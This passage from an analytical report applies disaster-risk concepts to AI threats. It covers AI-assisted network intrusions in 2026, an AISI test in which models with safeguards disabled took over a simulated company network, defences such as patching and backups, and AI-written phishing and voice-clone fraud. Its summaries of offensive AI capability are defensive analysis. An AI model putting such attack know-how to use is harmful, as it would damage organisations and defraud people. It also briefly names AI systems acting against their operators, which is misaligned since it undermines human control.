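However, the conclusion comes from the choice to divide, and other versions of the formula avoid it. On the UN expert group's 1979 scale, vulnerability cannot exceed 1, so people who cannot cope at all lose everything that was exposed, a terrible but finite loss. INFORM multiplies by a score for lack of coping capacity that cannot exceed 10, so its risk scores are also capped.

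Infinite risks are also useless for setting priorities. If the ability to cope is zero, the formula gives the same infinite risk for a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe as for a one-in-ten chance, and halving exposure doesn't lower it.

Hendrycks and Mazeika's own measure of reliability works better. A system that succeeds 90 percent of the time has one "nine" of reliability, and one that succeeds 99.99 percent of the time has four. Each extra nine makes failure ten times less likely. If the chance of a permanent catastrophe is 1 percent every year, the average wait for it is 100 years, and one more nine extends the wait to 1,000 years. Reducing the chance of catastrophe is therefore worthwhile even if nobody could recover from one.

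Bangladesh could learn from the 1970 cyclone and improve its defences, but a society cannot do this after an extinction. It therefore has to judge its defences against extinction before the real event happens, and it can tolerate only a far lower probability of extinction than of a disaster it could recover from.

### AI as a process that changes every factor

In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing for policymakers from the UN's disaster office, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) asked which known hazards could grow into a global catastrophe. They defined this as an event that kills at least 10 percent of the world's population or changes humanity's future course. By comparison, they estimated that COVID-19 killed about 0.1 percent.

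They began with the 302 hazards on the UN's list at the time and asked specialists which ones could escalate that far. They used 254 responses and picked the 10 hazards with the highest agreement:

- **Geological:** volcanic gases and aerosols
- **Biological:** deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance and harmful algal blooms
- **Technological:** nuclear weapons and nuclear winter, radiation, infrastructure disruption, and hazards from internet-connected devices
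- **Social:** international armed conflict and the environmental damage it causes

Agreement is the share of people rating a hazard who thought it could escalate. It was 100 percent for international armed conflict (all 26 respondents) and 49 percent for flash floods (38 of 77). The researchers excluded hazards with fewer than five ratings, but a hazard that all five of its raters thought could escalate would still rank above one that 90 of 100 thought could. The ten hazards are a reasonable list to study, but the method does not measure how likely or how deadly each one is.

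AI was not among the 302 hazards considered, so it could not be one of the ten selected. Respondents said that AI and climate change were missing from the list. Stauffer and colleagues call AI a "transformative process" that could magnify hazards, exposures and vulnerabilities, and their examples cover all three. AI could worsen a hazard by helping someone create a deadlier pathogen. Putting AI systems in charge of critical infrastructure would increase exposure to their failures. False information could leave people more vulnerable to other threats.

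AI has been described both as something that makes existing hazards worse and as an existential risk in itself. These descriptions are compatible if they refer to different events, and "AI" is too broad a term to have a single place in the formula. When a criminal uses AI to write malware, the AI makes an existing hazard worse, but when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions, the system's own behaviour is the hazard.

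According to the briefing, one trait of escalating hazards is that they overwhelm established response and recovery services, as Hurricane Katrina did in the United States in 2005. Defences that work well in ordinary years may therefore fail in the worst year.

### The UN hazard list in 2025

Stauffer and colleagues suggested that their findings could inform the next version of the UN list, which came out in 2025. According to UNDRR's *Hazard definition and classification review* (2025), 330 authors and reviewers from more than 150 organisations took part, and the new list has 281 hazards. The full list, in UNDRR's *2025 Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs) online reference* (2025), still does not include AI.

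The rules for inclusion probably explain the gap. *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025), a draft technical report by UNDRR and the International Science Council, describes how the original compilers chose hazards. Each hazard had to be able to affect a community, have a measurable extent in space and time, and allow for both proactive and reactive measures. The compilers left out complex human processes and underlying drivers of risk, such as climate change. AI has so many uses that it would be hard to fit into such a list.

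The list covers some of the harm people can do with AI. It includes seven cyber hazards: malware, data breaches, advanced persistent threats, denial of service, supply chain attacks, cyberbullying, and social engineering, which includes phishing. It also has entries for many infectious diseases and for biological agents, but none for false political media or for AI systems that escape control.

The changes to the cyber entries bear directly on where a hazard begins. The earlier list included misconfigured software and hazards related to internet-connected devices. The revisers replaced these and three other entries with advanced persistent threats, denial of service, supply chain attacks and social engineering. Misconfigured software is a weakness that someone might exploit, while a supply chain attack is an attempt to exploit one. The UN list has therefore moved towards treating the attack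 as the hazard and leaving the weakness to be counted as vulnerability. (The revision also removed the separate entry for internet-connected devices, one of the ten escalating hazards of 2023.)

The definitions are not fully consistent. In UNDRR's *Cyber Hazards* (2025), malware is a tool, an advanced persistent threat is the work of a skilled and well-funded adversary, social engineering is a set of techniques, and a data breach is the result of a security failure. A single break-in could involve all four, so adding up the losses from each would count the same damage several times. The full list also includes international armed conflict, even though UNDRR's note on the word "hazard" excludes it.

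Exposure and vulnerability have no equivalent list. In 2020 the project's technical working group recommended more work on how to measure them. In the 2025 draft, UNDRR and ISC acknowledge that "no comparable work has been conducted" on either. Analysts can look up a standard description of phishing, but not a standard measure of how exposed or vulnerable a company is to it. To assess an AI threat, they have to find their own measures, such as the number of organisations running software with a known flaw.

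### The chain from model to harm

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, which they revised in 2025, divide the path to harm into stages instead of factors. Their main example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends deceptive messages written for particular people. Each kind of intervention comes just before the stage it is meant to prevent or weaken:

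| Stage | In the example | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company builds a model that can write convincing messages | Capability-modifying: train the model to refuse harmful requests |
| Diffusion | The model becomes available to criminals | Capability-modifying: limit who can use it |
| Use | A criminal uses it to target an arms manufacturer's staff | Avoidance: make staff contact details harder to find, or punish misuse |
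| Initial harm | The criminal gains access to secret files | Defence: train staff to spot phishing, or let fewer people open the files |
| Impact | A foreign state buys the files and uses them to build weapons | Remedy: plant false documents among the real ones |

They group avoidance, defence and remedy as adaptation, which takes as given which AI capabilities exist and how widely they spread. They compare this with adapting to climate change, for example by building flood defences, as opposed to cutting emissions.

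One argument for adaptation is that controlling capabilities will become harder. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for about a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 used. People who can download a model can often remove its safeguards cheaply. Restrictions also hinder legitimate users, since a model that knows less virology is less useful to medical researchers as well as to bioterrorists.

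These are good reasons to want adaptation, but they do not show that it will be enough. Bernardi and colleagues present it as a complement to controlling capabilities, and they make no claims about the merits of the measures they list. They also recommend releasing powerful models in stages, which temporarily limits the hazard so that society has more time to adapt.

Defence and remedy are easy to translate into the disaster formula, but avoidance is harder to place. Staff training lowers vulnerability because fewer attacks succeed, and letting fewer employees open the secret files lowers exposure. Remedy lowers the damage from each successful attack, which was counted as part of vulnerability in the previous section but which the UN might count as capacity.

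### Where the hazard begins

Road safety shows that the same measure can be classified differently depending on how the hazard is defined. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay on the same framework, cites the fall in road deaths after about 1970 as a success for adaptation, since the number of vehicles kept growing. It credits seatbelts, airbags, safety campaigns and the enforcement of speed limits. Hendrycks and Mazeika agree that a seatbelt lowers vulnerability, but they count driving more slowly as a reduction in the hazard. A speed limit is hardening if the hazard is the existence of cars, but a hazard-side measure if the hazard is a car travelling at a dangerous speed.

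AI threats raise the same problem. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write fraudulent emails and then sends them to a company's staff. The hazard could be the model's ability to write such emails, the criminal's misuse of the model to write them, or the attack that begins when the emails go out. Each choice draws the line between hazard-side measures and hardening in a different place:

| Measure | If the hazard is the model | If the hazard is its misuse | If the hazard is the attack |
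|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the model | Hazard-side | Hazard-side | Hazard-side |
| Prosecute people who misuse it (avoidance) | Hardening | Hazard-side | Hazard-side |
| Close the criminal's email accounts (avoidance) | Hardening | Hardening | Hazard-side |
| Keep staff addresses private (avoidance) | Hardening | Hardening | Hardening |
| Train staff to spot phishing (defence) | Hardening | Hardening | Hardening |
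| Compensate victims (remedy) | Hardening | Hardening | Hardening |

Prosecution deters people from misusing the model but does not change the model itself. Closing the accounts stops the criminal from sending emails but not from writing them. Keeping addresses private counts as hardening in every column because it prevents the criminal from reaching the staff. Avoidance therefore may or may not count as hardening, while defence and remedy always do.

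Researchers also classify alignment research differently. Hendrycks and Mazeika say it lowers the hazard, whereas Bernardi and colleagues count work on making AI systems act as people wish as a defence against loss of control. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that the same events can fit their framework in "various equally valid ways".

The cases that follow treat **the attack as the hazard**, whether or not it succeeds. The attack might be an attempted break-in, a fraudulent message, the release of a pathogen or a campaign to deceive voters. Where there is no human attacker, the hazard is an AI system starting to act against its operators' intentions. In that case, alignment is a way to reduce the hazard, which is how Hendrycks and Mazeika classify it.

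Treating the attack as the hazard keeps hardening from being defined too broadly or too narrowly. If the hazard were the model, almost everything except withholding it would count as hardening, including police raids and prison sentences. A finding that hardening was enough would then be little evidence of how well people could withstand attacks. If the hazard were a successful break-in, even a lock would be a hazard-side measure, and hardening would consist of little more than backups and compensation. Treating the attack as the hazard also matches most of the UN's cyber entries. Disaster researchers likewise treat the storm as the hazard in a cyclone, not the warm sea that feeds it.

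This choice means that some hazard-side measures do not restrict AI. Prosecuting fraudsters and refusing to sell dangerous biological materials both make attacks rarer without limiting anyone's access to a model. If hardening cannot make a threat tolerable, governments may still have ways like these to reduce the hazard. The estimates of future attacks assume that existing laws and policing continue, and any new enforcement counts as a hazard-side measure. When attackers give up because their targets have become too well protected, the drop in attacks counts as an effect of hardening.

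The hazard depends on more than the number of attacks, because a more capable model may also make each attack more likely to succeed. A company whose staff spot nearly all of today's phishing emails may do much worse against more convincing ones, even if staff training has not changed.

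## AI-assisted attacks on computer networks

Breaking into a well-run computer network used to take skilled people days or weeks. AI agents, programs in which a language model plans steps and carries them out with software tools, now do much of this work in hours. The hazard is the attempted intrusion. Exposure consists of the systems an intruder can reach, especially those on the public internet. Vulnerability consists mainly of software flaws whose fixes the owner hasn't installed and weak access rules, such as a forgotten account that still has access to the payroll server. Capacity includes backups and the ability to run a hospital, power grid or waterworks by hand while the computers are down. Intruders also get in by deceiving staff, which the next section covers.

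### The rise in autumn 2026

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises UK organisations on security and helps them handle serious incidents. On 24 November 2026, three of its officials reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026). The attackers were combining cheap open models, or illegally resold access to commercial ones, with software designed for "red teaming", in which specialists test a network by attacking it with its owner's permission.

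Such tools need little direction. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker gave an AI agent only basic instructions, and the agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

The best numbers come from Japan, where companies must report leaks of personal data to a national commission. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the commission received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month from April to June. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for all of September and 1,256 for the previous fiscal year. The daily rate in those 16 days was therefore about five times September's and fifteen times the previous fiscal year's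 average. The count excludes financial and telecommunications firms.

These reports count successful break-ins, which depend on exposure and vulnerability as well as on the number of attempts, so they do not measure the hazard directly. One attack on a cloud supplier can also produce reports from many of its customers. Nippon.com reported that AI tools are thought to be behind many of the breaches, but did not say what share.

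On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers had been using AI since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement. Earlier that week, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, as Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The warnings confirm that the problem extends well beyond Japan, but they don't show how large it is because neither agency gave a total.

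### Would good practice have been enough?

The NCSC officials also wrote that "nearly everything the NCSC has seen can be prevented" by good security practice. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses. This is the strongest evidence for hardening because it comes from real attacks by people who already had AI.

The FBI said hackers using AI agents chain several small misconfigurations together until they gain administrator control, according to The Next Web's *FBI warns hackers are using AI agents against government and infrastructure* (2026). Fixing one of those misconfigurations may therefore stop the whole attack. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials, as Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

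The NCSC's statement is still a judgment. The centre gave no count of incidents, so "nearly everything" could mean 90 percent or 99 percent. Out of 1,000 attacks that would otherwise succeed, 100 would get through at 90 percent and 10 at 99 percent. The judgment also covers only the attacks the centre has seen, so it probably misses any quiet attackers. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that today's tools are noisy and easy to detect, but that officials warned future ones may be stealthier.

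The victims could also have followed good practice beforehand, but they had not. The UK government's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies organisations that have five basic protections, including prompt updates and access control. According to government figures, certified organisations make 92 percent fewer insurance claims, although careful organisations are also more likely to seek a certificate. In the government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025*, only 3 percent of businesses said they adhered to the scheme. A single company can clearly adopt basic protections, but no country has yet shown that nearly all its companies will do so.

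### A better-defended network falls

A week after the NCSC's statement, a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, showed what stronger attackers might do. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security controls than AISI's earlier network, "The Last Ones", and no deliberately planted way in. AISI switched off the models' misuse safeguards and let them attack without human help.

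KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) gives the results in more detail:

| Model | Completed runs in which it took over the network | Median cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 |

The fastest successful attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra, attacking a thousand such networks would cost about $168,000, which many criminal groups could afford.

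The two models succeeded consistently, in all 23 runs, but every run used the same network, so the results cannot show what share of real networks the models could compromise. Zero Energy had no security team to notice the intrusion, no cloud systems and no real users, and it was smaller than most company networks. A configuration mistake also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended. The NCSC warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

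Even so, the test weakens the case for relying on good practice alone. AISI designed Zero Energy with the NCSC and followed many of the recommended defences, yet two models breached it on every attempt. The attackers the NCSC saw in the autumn mostly used cheaper, weaker models, but the centre expects open models to have comparable abilities during 2027. Hardening is also judged as if the capability were already in wide use. Defences therefore have to withstand attackers like GPT-6.2 Astra, and they will probably need to detect and contain intruders as well as keep them out.

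### Logins and internet exposure

Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone app, so a stolen password alone no longer opens an account. Meyer, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied Microsoft business accounts with suspicious activity and reviewed accounts by hand to see which intruders had taken over. They estimated that multi-factor login cut the risk of compromise by 99.2 percent, or 98.6 percent if the password had already leaked. People who turn it on may be more careful in other ways, but that is unlikely to explain a roughly hundredfold difference.

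Whole organisations seem to gain much less from multi-factor login. In *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' security questionnaires with their insurance claims. Organisations with multi-factor login on all their important access points were only 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack. Organisations that used secure settings on servers, operating systems and applications were 5.58 times less likely to have an incident, the largest effect of any measure in the study.

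The two results are compatible because an intruder needs only one way in. Suppose a company has 500 accounts, and an intruder has a 1 percent chance of taking over each one in a given year. The chance of losing at least one is 99 percent. If multi-factor login makes every account a hundred times safer, that chance falls to about 5 percent. If the company leaves ten accounts without multi-factor login, the chance rises to about 14 percent. An intruder who exploits a flaw in a server may not need an account at all.

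Taking services off the public internet lowers exposure, and insurance data suggest the effect is large. In its *2024 Cyber Claims Report*, the insurer Coalition found that customers with one common model of Cisco firewall exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim, and those with exposed Fortinet devices were about twice as likely. Companies that leave such devices exposed may have other weaknesses too, so removing the devices would probably not eliminate the whole difference. CISA says organisations that join its free scanning service typically reduce their exposure by 40 percent within a year, but this figure has no comparison group.

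Some services have to stay online because customers use them. An intruder who gets in through one of these may then reach systems that are not connected to the internet. The NCSC therefore recommends "zero trust", in which a network checks every request, including requests from inside. This reduces what an intruder can reach with a single stolen account.

### Removing a whole class of flaws

Many serious flaws come from programs reading or writing outside their allotted memory, which can let an attacker take control. Older languages such as C and C++ rely on programmers to prevent this. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent nearly all such mistakes automatically.

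Google began moving new Android code to memory-safe languages around 2019. Memory errors made up 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities that year, 24 percent by 2024 and less than 20 percent in 2025. The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so their share did not shrink merely because other flaws became more common. Google did not have to rewrite all its old code, because most memory errors turn up in new or recently changed code, and older code becomes safer as people find and fix its mistakes.

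Jeff Vander Stoep, who works on Android security, reported in *Rust in Android* (2025) that Google had found one potential memory-safety flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. The rate in its C and C++ code was about 1,000 per million. Some of this roughly 5,000-fold difference may exist because the Rust code is newer and researchers have had less time to examine it. But even if they eventually found fifty times as many flaws in the Rust code, its rate would still be about 100 times lower than that of the C and C++ code.

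Memory safety is attractive because it removes flaws that attackers could otherwise find by searching harder. However, progress can be slow, and Android's improvement took about six years. Memory safety also doesn't prevent attacks that use stolen credentials or misconfigured systems, both of which played a large part in the attacks of 2026.

### Finding flaws with AI and installing the fixes

Defenders can use AI to find flaws before attackers do. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven teams' systems searched widely used open-source software without human help. Together the systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws and produced patches for 11. The average task cost about $152.

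AI has since moved from competitions to everyday software. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high severity. By November, large software makers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, according to the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had received more than a thousand fixes in one month.

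These numbers show that AI speeds up repair, but not that fewer attacks succeed. Owners still have to install the fixes, and publishing a fix can help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, while mass exploitation typically began within five days.

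Patching speed strongly affects how many flaws are still open when attackers start. If organisations fixed a constant share of the remaining flaws each day and took 55 days to fix half, 94 percent would still be open on day five. If they fixed half of the remaining flaws every 12 hours, only 0.1 percent would be. But if AI let attackers start after one day instead of five, a quarter would still be open even at the faster pace. The NCSC now advises organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours.

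Phones and browsers can update themselves, but company servers are harder to update automatically because one update may break other programs that depend on them. The risk of disruption is one reason defenders use AI more cautiously than attackers do. An attacker's agent can try again after a mistake, while a defender's agent might shut down a hospital's records. In September, Chismon warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers could. The FBI advises a compromise in which software automatically revokes stolen credentials and isolates infected machines, and staff then review what it did.

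### Old equipment

Some machines cannot be patched quickly, or at all. A hospital scanner or a controller in a water plant may run for decades, long after its maker has stopped issuing updates. Even when a fix exists, installing it may mean shutting the plant down. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC blames years of underinvestment, which it calls "tech on the cheap", for leaving organisations with old weaknesses for AI to find.

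The WannaCry attack of May 2017 showed the harm that can result from running unpatched or unsupported software. WannaCry was ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw that WannaCry used almost two months before the attack. The UK's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 34 percent of hospital trusts in England and led to the cancellation of an estimated 19,000 appointments. All the infected health service organisations had unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows.

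Owners can protect a machine they cannot patch by separating it from the internet and from most of their own network. This lowers exposure but leaves the flaw in place, so it works only as long as nobody connects the machine to something else. The NCSC advises owners to replace or remove any internet-facing system they cannot scan, patch or monitor, and to assume until then that it may already be compromised. Replacement takes money and often years, while the NCSC expects the stronger attackers within about a year.

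### Shared suppliers

Even a careful company can be exposed to data breaches through its suppliers. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports an MM Research Institute survey that found 52 of Japan's 237 data breach cases in November came through business cloud service providers. Such cases had stayed below 10 a month until the summer. An attack on KARTE, an information distribution service, on 13 November led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies.

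Those companies could have followed every rule on their own systems and still lost data. Their main protection was to give the supplier less of it, which would have lowered their exposure. The supplier can protect all its customers at once, but attackers also gain much more by breaching it than by breaching any one customer, so those who choose their targets are more likely to target it.

Emergency help can also be hard to get. Kobie (2026) reports in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* that some security firms have been refusing new clients because they cannot keep up with the rise in attacks, although others disagree that there is a general shortage.

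### Outages from hurried patching

Fast patching can itself break things. A run of outages in November 2026 drew attention to the problem. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report, list these among others:

| Date | What failed | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft 365, including email | A failed server upgrade and a hidden defect in a network fix |
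| 13 November | US Federal Aviation Administration network; flights grounded for over four hours | A network malfunction |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase payments | A software bug |
| 17 November | A classified network at the US National Security Agency (NSA) | Security patching, according to the director of national intelligence |

The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack. Only the NSA outage has a clear link to security patching. The director, Jay Clayton, said that AI had helped find sweeping vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and that some systems had failed to restart after an urgent round of updates to it. Microsoft did not say what its network fix was for, so the evidence does not support attributing all four outages to AI-driven patching.

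Faulty updates can still cause widespread disruption. In July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. Software makers can limit such accidents by sending an update to a small share of machines first. But testing also gives attackers more time to exploit the unpatched flaw, so patching within hours makes sense mainly for systems that attackers can reach from the internet. Machines that an intruder is unlikely to reach can wait for more testing.

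### Recovery and operation by hand

When an attack succeeds, the loss depends heavily on how quickly the victim can recover. In a 2024 survey by the security company Sophos, the median recovery cost was $3 million for ransomware victims whose backups had been compromised, compared with $375,000 for those whose backups had survived. Of the victims surveyed, 94 percent said the attackers had tried to compromise their backups. A backup therefore needs to be kept where an intruder on the main network cannot alter it, and its owner needs to have practised restoring it.

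Essential services also need a way to keep running during an attack. In December 2015 attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over the control systems of three regional power companies. Workers drove to substations and closed the circuit breakers by hand, restoring supply within about six hours. When hackers made a water tank overflow in Muleshoe, Texas, in January 2024, the operators switched to manual control and the town kept its water.

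Both attacks were limited, and both utilities still had manual controls and staff who knew how to use them. A utility that removes its manual controls to save money loses this capacity, even if the number of attacks stays the same.

Hospitals are harder to run with paper records than with computers. In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay studied US hospitals and found that the number of patients treated fell by 17 to 25 percent in the first week of a ransomware attack, and that deaths rose among patients already in hospital when the attack began. They estimated that such attacks killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, from 2016 to 2021. Using paper records and diverting ambulances reduces the harm but does not bring it close to zero.

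### Residual risk and verdict

A rough calculation suggests how much of the recent rise hardening could offset. It combines the increases in Japan's breach reports with the two largest reductions found among better-protected organisations:

| Rise in breaches | Level left if breaches fall 5.58-fold (Marsh McLennan) | Level left if breaches fall by 92% (Cyber Essentials) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times September's rate | 0.9 | 0.4 |
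| 15 times the previous year's rate | 2.7 | 1.2 |

A level of 1 means no more breaches than before the rise. The calculation overstates today's defences, because its figures for the reductions come from other countries and from years when attackers had weaker tools, and because it assumes that every organisation would adopt protections that only a minority have now. But it also omits improvements that the earlier data could not reflect, such as AI that finds flaws or much faster patching. At best, the known measures would return ordinary breaches to around the level that societies already tolerated.

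Losses in the worst year are a bigger problem than average annual losses. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that classifies major cyber incidents, estimated that the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the UK economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations, mostly through lost business in the supply chain. An attack on a widely used supplier, or on several hospitals and power companies simultaneously, could cost much more and kill people. Separate backups, manual controls and a choice of suppliers would reduce that risk, but nobody has measured how well they would work against many capable AI agents attacking at once.

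Ordinary intrusions pass the test if most organisations adopt existing protections. The attackers seen in late 2026 relied on known weaknesses, and the measures against those weaknesses work and are mostly affordable. Attacks on essential services and shared suppliers do not pass yet. AISI's result suggests that good practice without active monitoring will not keep out the strongest models, and old equipment will take longer to replace than those models' abilities will take to spread.

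For these targets, hazard-side measures have to cover the gap while owners replace equipment and separate their networks, for example by limiting who can use the most capable models for hacking. The gap should shrink as software makers remove flaws faster than they add them. It would be good evidence that the gap had closed if a fully patched network with an active security team withstood the best models in a test. If the models routinely breached such networks too, the conclusion about ordinary intrusions would also have to change.

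## Phishing and impersonation with generated text, voices and faces

Phishing uses deceptive messages to obtain passwords, access or money. AI can write these messages and clone the voice or face of someone the victim trusts. A fully patched network gives little protection if an employee types a password into a fake login page, or if a customer sends money to a criminal posing as the bank.

The hazard is the deceptive message or call. Exposure is the people it can reach and the accounts and payment channels they control. Vulnerability is the chance that a person it reaches will hand over money or access, which depends on whether they believe the message and on what the system then lets them do. Suppose 1,000 employees receive a link to a fake login page and 100 of them believe it. The attacker gets 100 accounts if a password is enough to log in, but none if logging in also requires something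 that employees cannot give away.

### What AI adds to the hazard

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent test emails to 101 volunteers from around universities, who expected marketing messages:

| Type of email | Share who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
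| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

The AI emails drew four and a half times as many clicks as the spam, but no more than the experts' emails. Each group had only about 25 people, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points. Other results are mixed. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on AI-written phishing, includes a study in which human-written emails worked better. Current models may well be more persuasive than the ones in these trials.

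The savings from automation are clearer. Researching one target and writing the email by hand took about 34 minutes, while the automated version cost about four cents. At those rates, a thousand personalised emails would take a person about 560 hours, or cost about $40 with AI.

Longer deceptions need even more labour. In romance-baiting, criminals befriend someone online for weeks before suggesting a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations, many of them victims of trafficking. In one division of about 300 people, 87 percent worked on making contact and building trust, mostly by text. The researchers also had 22 volunteers chat for a week with two partners, without telling them that one was an AI. The AI got 46 percent to comply with a request, and the human got 18 percent.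 The sample is tiny, and complying with a request in a study is very different from handing over savings, but the result suggests that criminals could automate much of this work.

Cloned voices and faces let criminals imitate a specific person. In February 2026 the chairman of Fideuram, an Italian private bank, received a WhatsApp request that appeared to come from the chief executive of its parent company. A caller using a senior lawyer's cloned voice then confirmed the request, and the chairman had the finance department send €95 million abroad, according to unnamed sources cited in Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). In Hong Kong in 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of the finance chief and other colleagues.

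### Losses and attempts

Americans reported $20.877 billion in online crime losses to the FBI in 2025, 26 percent more than in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). The FBI's IC3, which collects these complaints, attributes $3 billion of the losses to business email compromise, in which a criminal typically poses as a manager or supplier to obtain a payment.

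The FBI has counted AI-related scams for the first time. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reports 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, about 4 percent of all reported losses. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* attributes $632 million of this to investment scams and just over $30 million to business email compromise. The FBI said the count could be too low. The real share is unknown because victims often cannot tell whether a criminal used AI.

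Loss figures also leave out the attempts that failed. In a foreword to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), BioCatch, which sells fraud detection, reports that it recorded 62 percent more scam attempts at nine UK financial institutions in 2025. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, found that losses from payments that victims were tricked into making rose by 19 percent, to £576.4 million, and cases rose by 7 percent. The two sources cover different groups of banks, but their figures suggest that attempts grew faster than successes.

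Exposure is hard to reduce because people need email, phones and bank accounts, but filters can block some messages. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, recognised 97 percent of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms on 18 genuine ones, though 18 is too few to show that false alarms are rare. An attacker could also afford, at four cents per email, to send about 36 times as many and get the same number through as before.

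### Training people

Many employers send staff simulated phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested this practice on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. They randomly assigned each employee to one of four kinds of training or to a control group that saw only an error page, then followed them through eight monthly campaigns.

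Trained staff were 9.5 percent less likely to click than untrained staff, an average difference of 1.7 percentage points. The wording of the email mattered far more. About 2 percent of staff clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 31 percent clicked on one about holiday policy. A fake DocuSign request fooled 11.1 percent of the control group and about 10 percent of the trained groups. An intruder may need only one click, and among 1,000 employees training would reduce the number from 111 to about 100.

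The effect was small partly because more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Staff who finished an interactive lesson were 19 percent less likely to click later, but few finished one, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with. The hospital's compulsory annual course made no measurable difference. Staff who had taken it recently clicked about as often as those who had taken it long before.

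Most earlier studies found that training helped, but many took place in laboratories, where volunteers gave the lessons their full attention, and several workplace studies had no untrained group for comparison. Ho and colleagues also cite research on 7,089 Korean organisations, in which those that spent more time on training had fewer security incidents, though they may also have been more careful in other ways.

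The other large workplace trial was more discouraging. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) found that 801 employees who were offered voluntary training clicked on two or more test emails, compared with 647 who were not offered it. A smaller 2024 trial by Lain and others found that training helped slightly, but emails that only warned of consequences worked just as well.

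Fifty-six percent of the San Diego staff clicked at least once in eight months, so the danger cannot come from a few careless people. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a study of AI-written workplace phishing, rejects the idea that users are "the weakest link" and points to workload, time pressure, workplace norms and imperfect defences. Disaster researchers use "vulnerability" in much the same way, without implying that something is wrong with the victim. The villagers of Char Khali were vulnerable because they had no warning. Similarly, an employee is vulnerable if one mistaken click can open the payroll system.

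### Logins that people cannot give away

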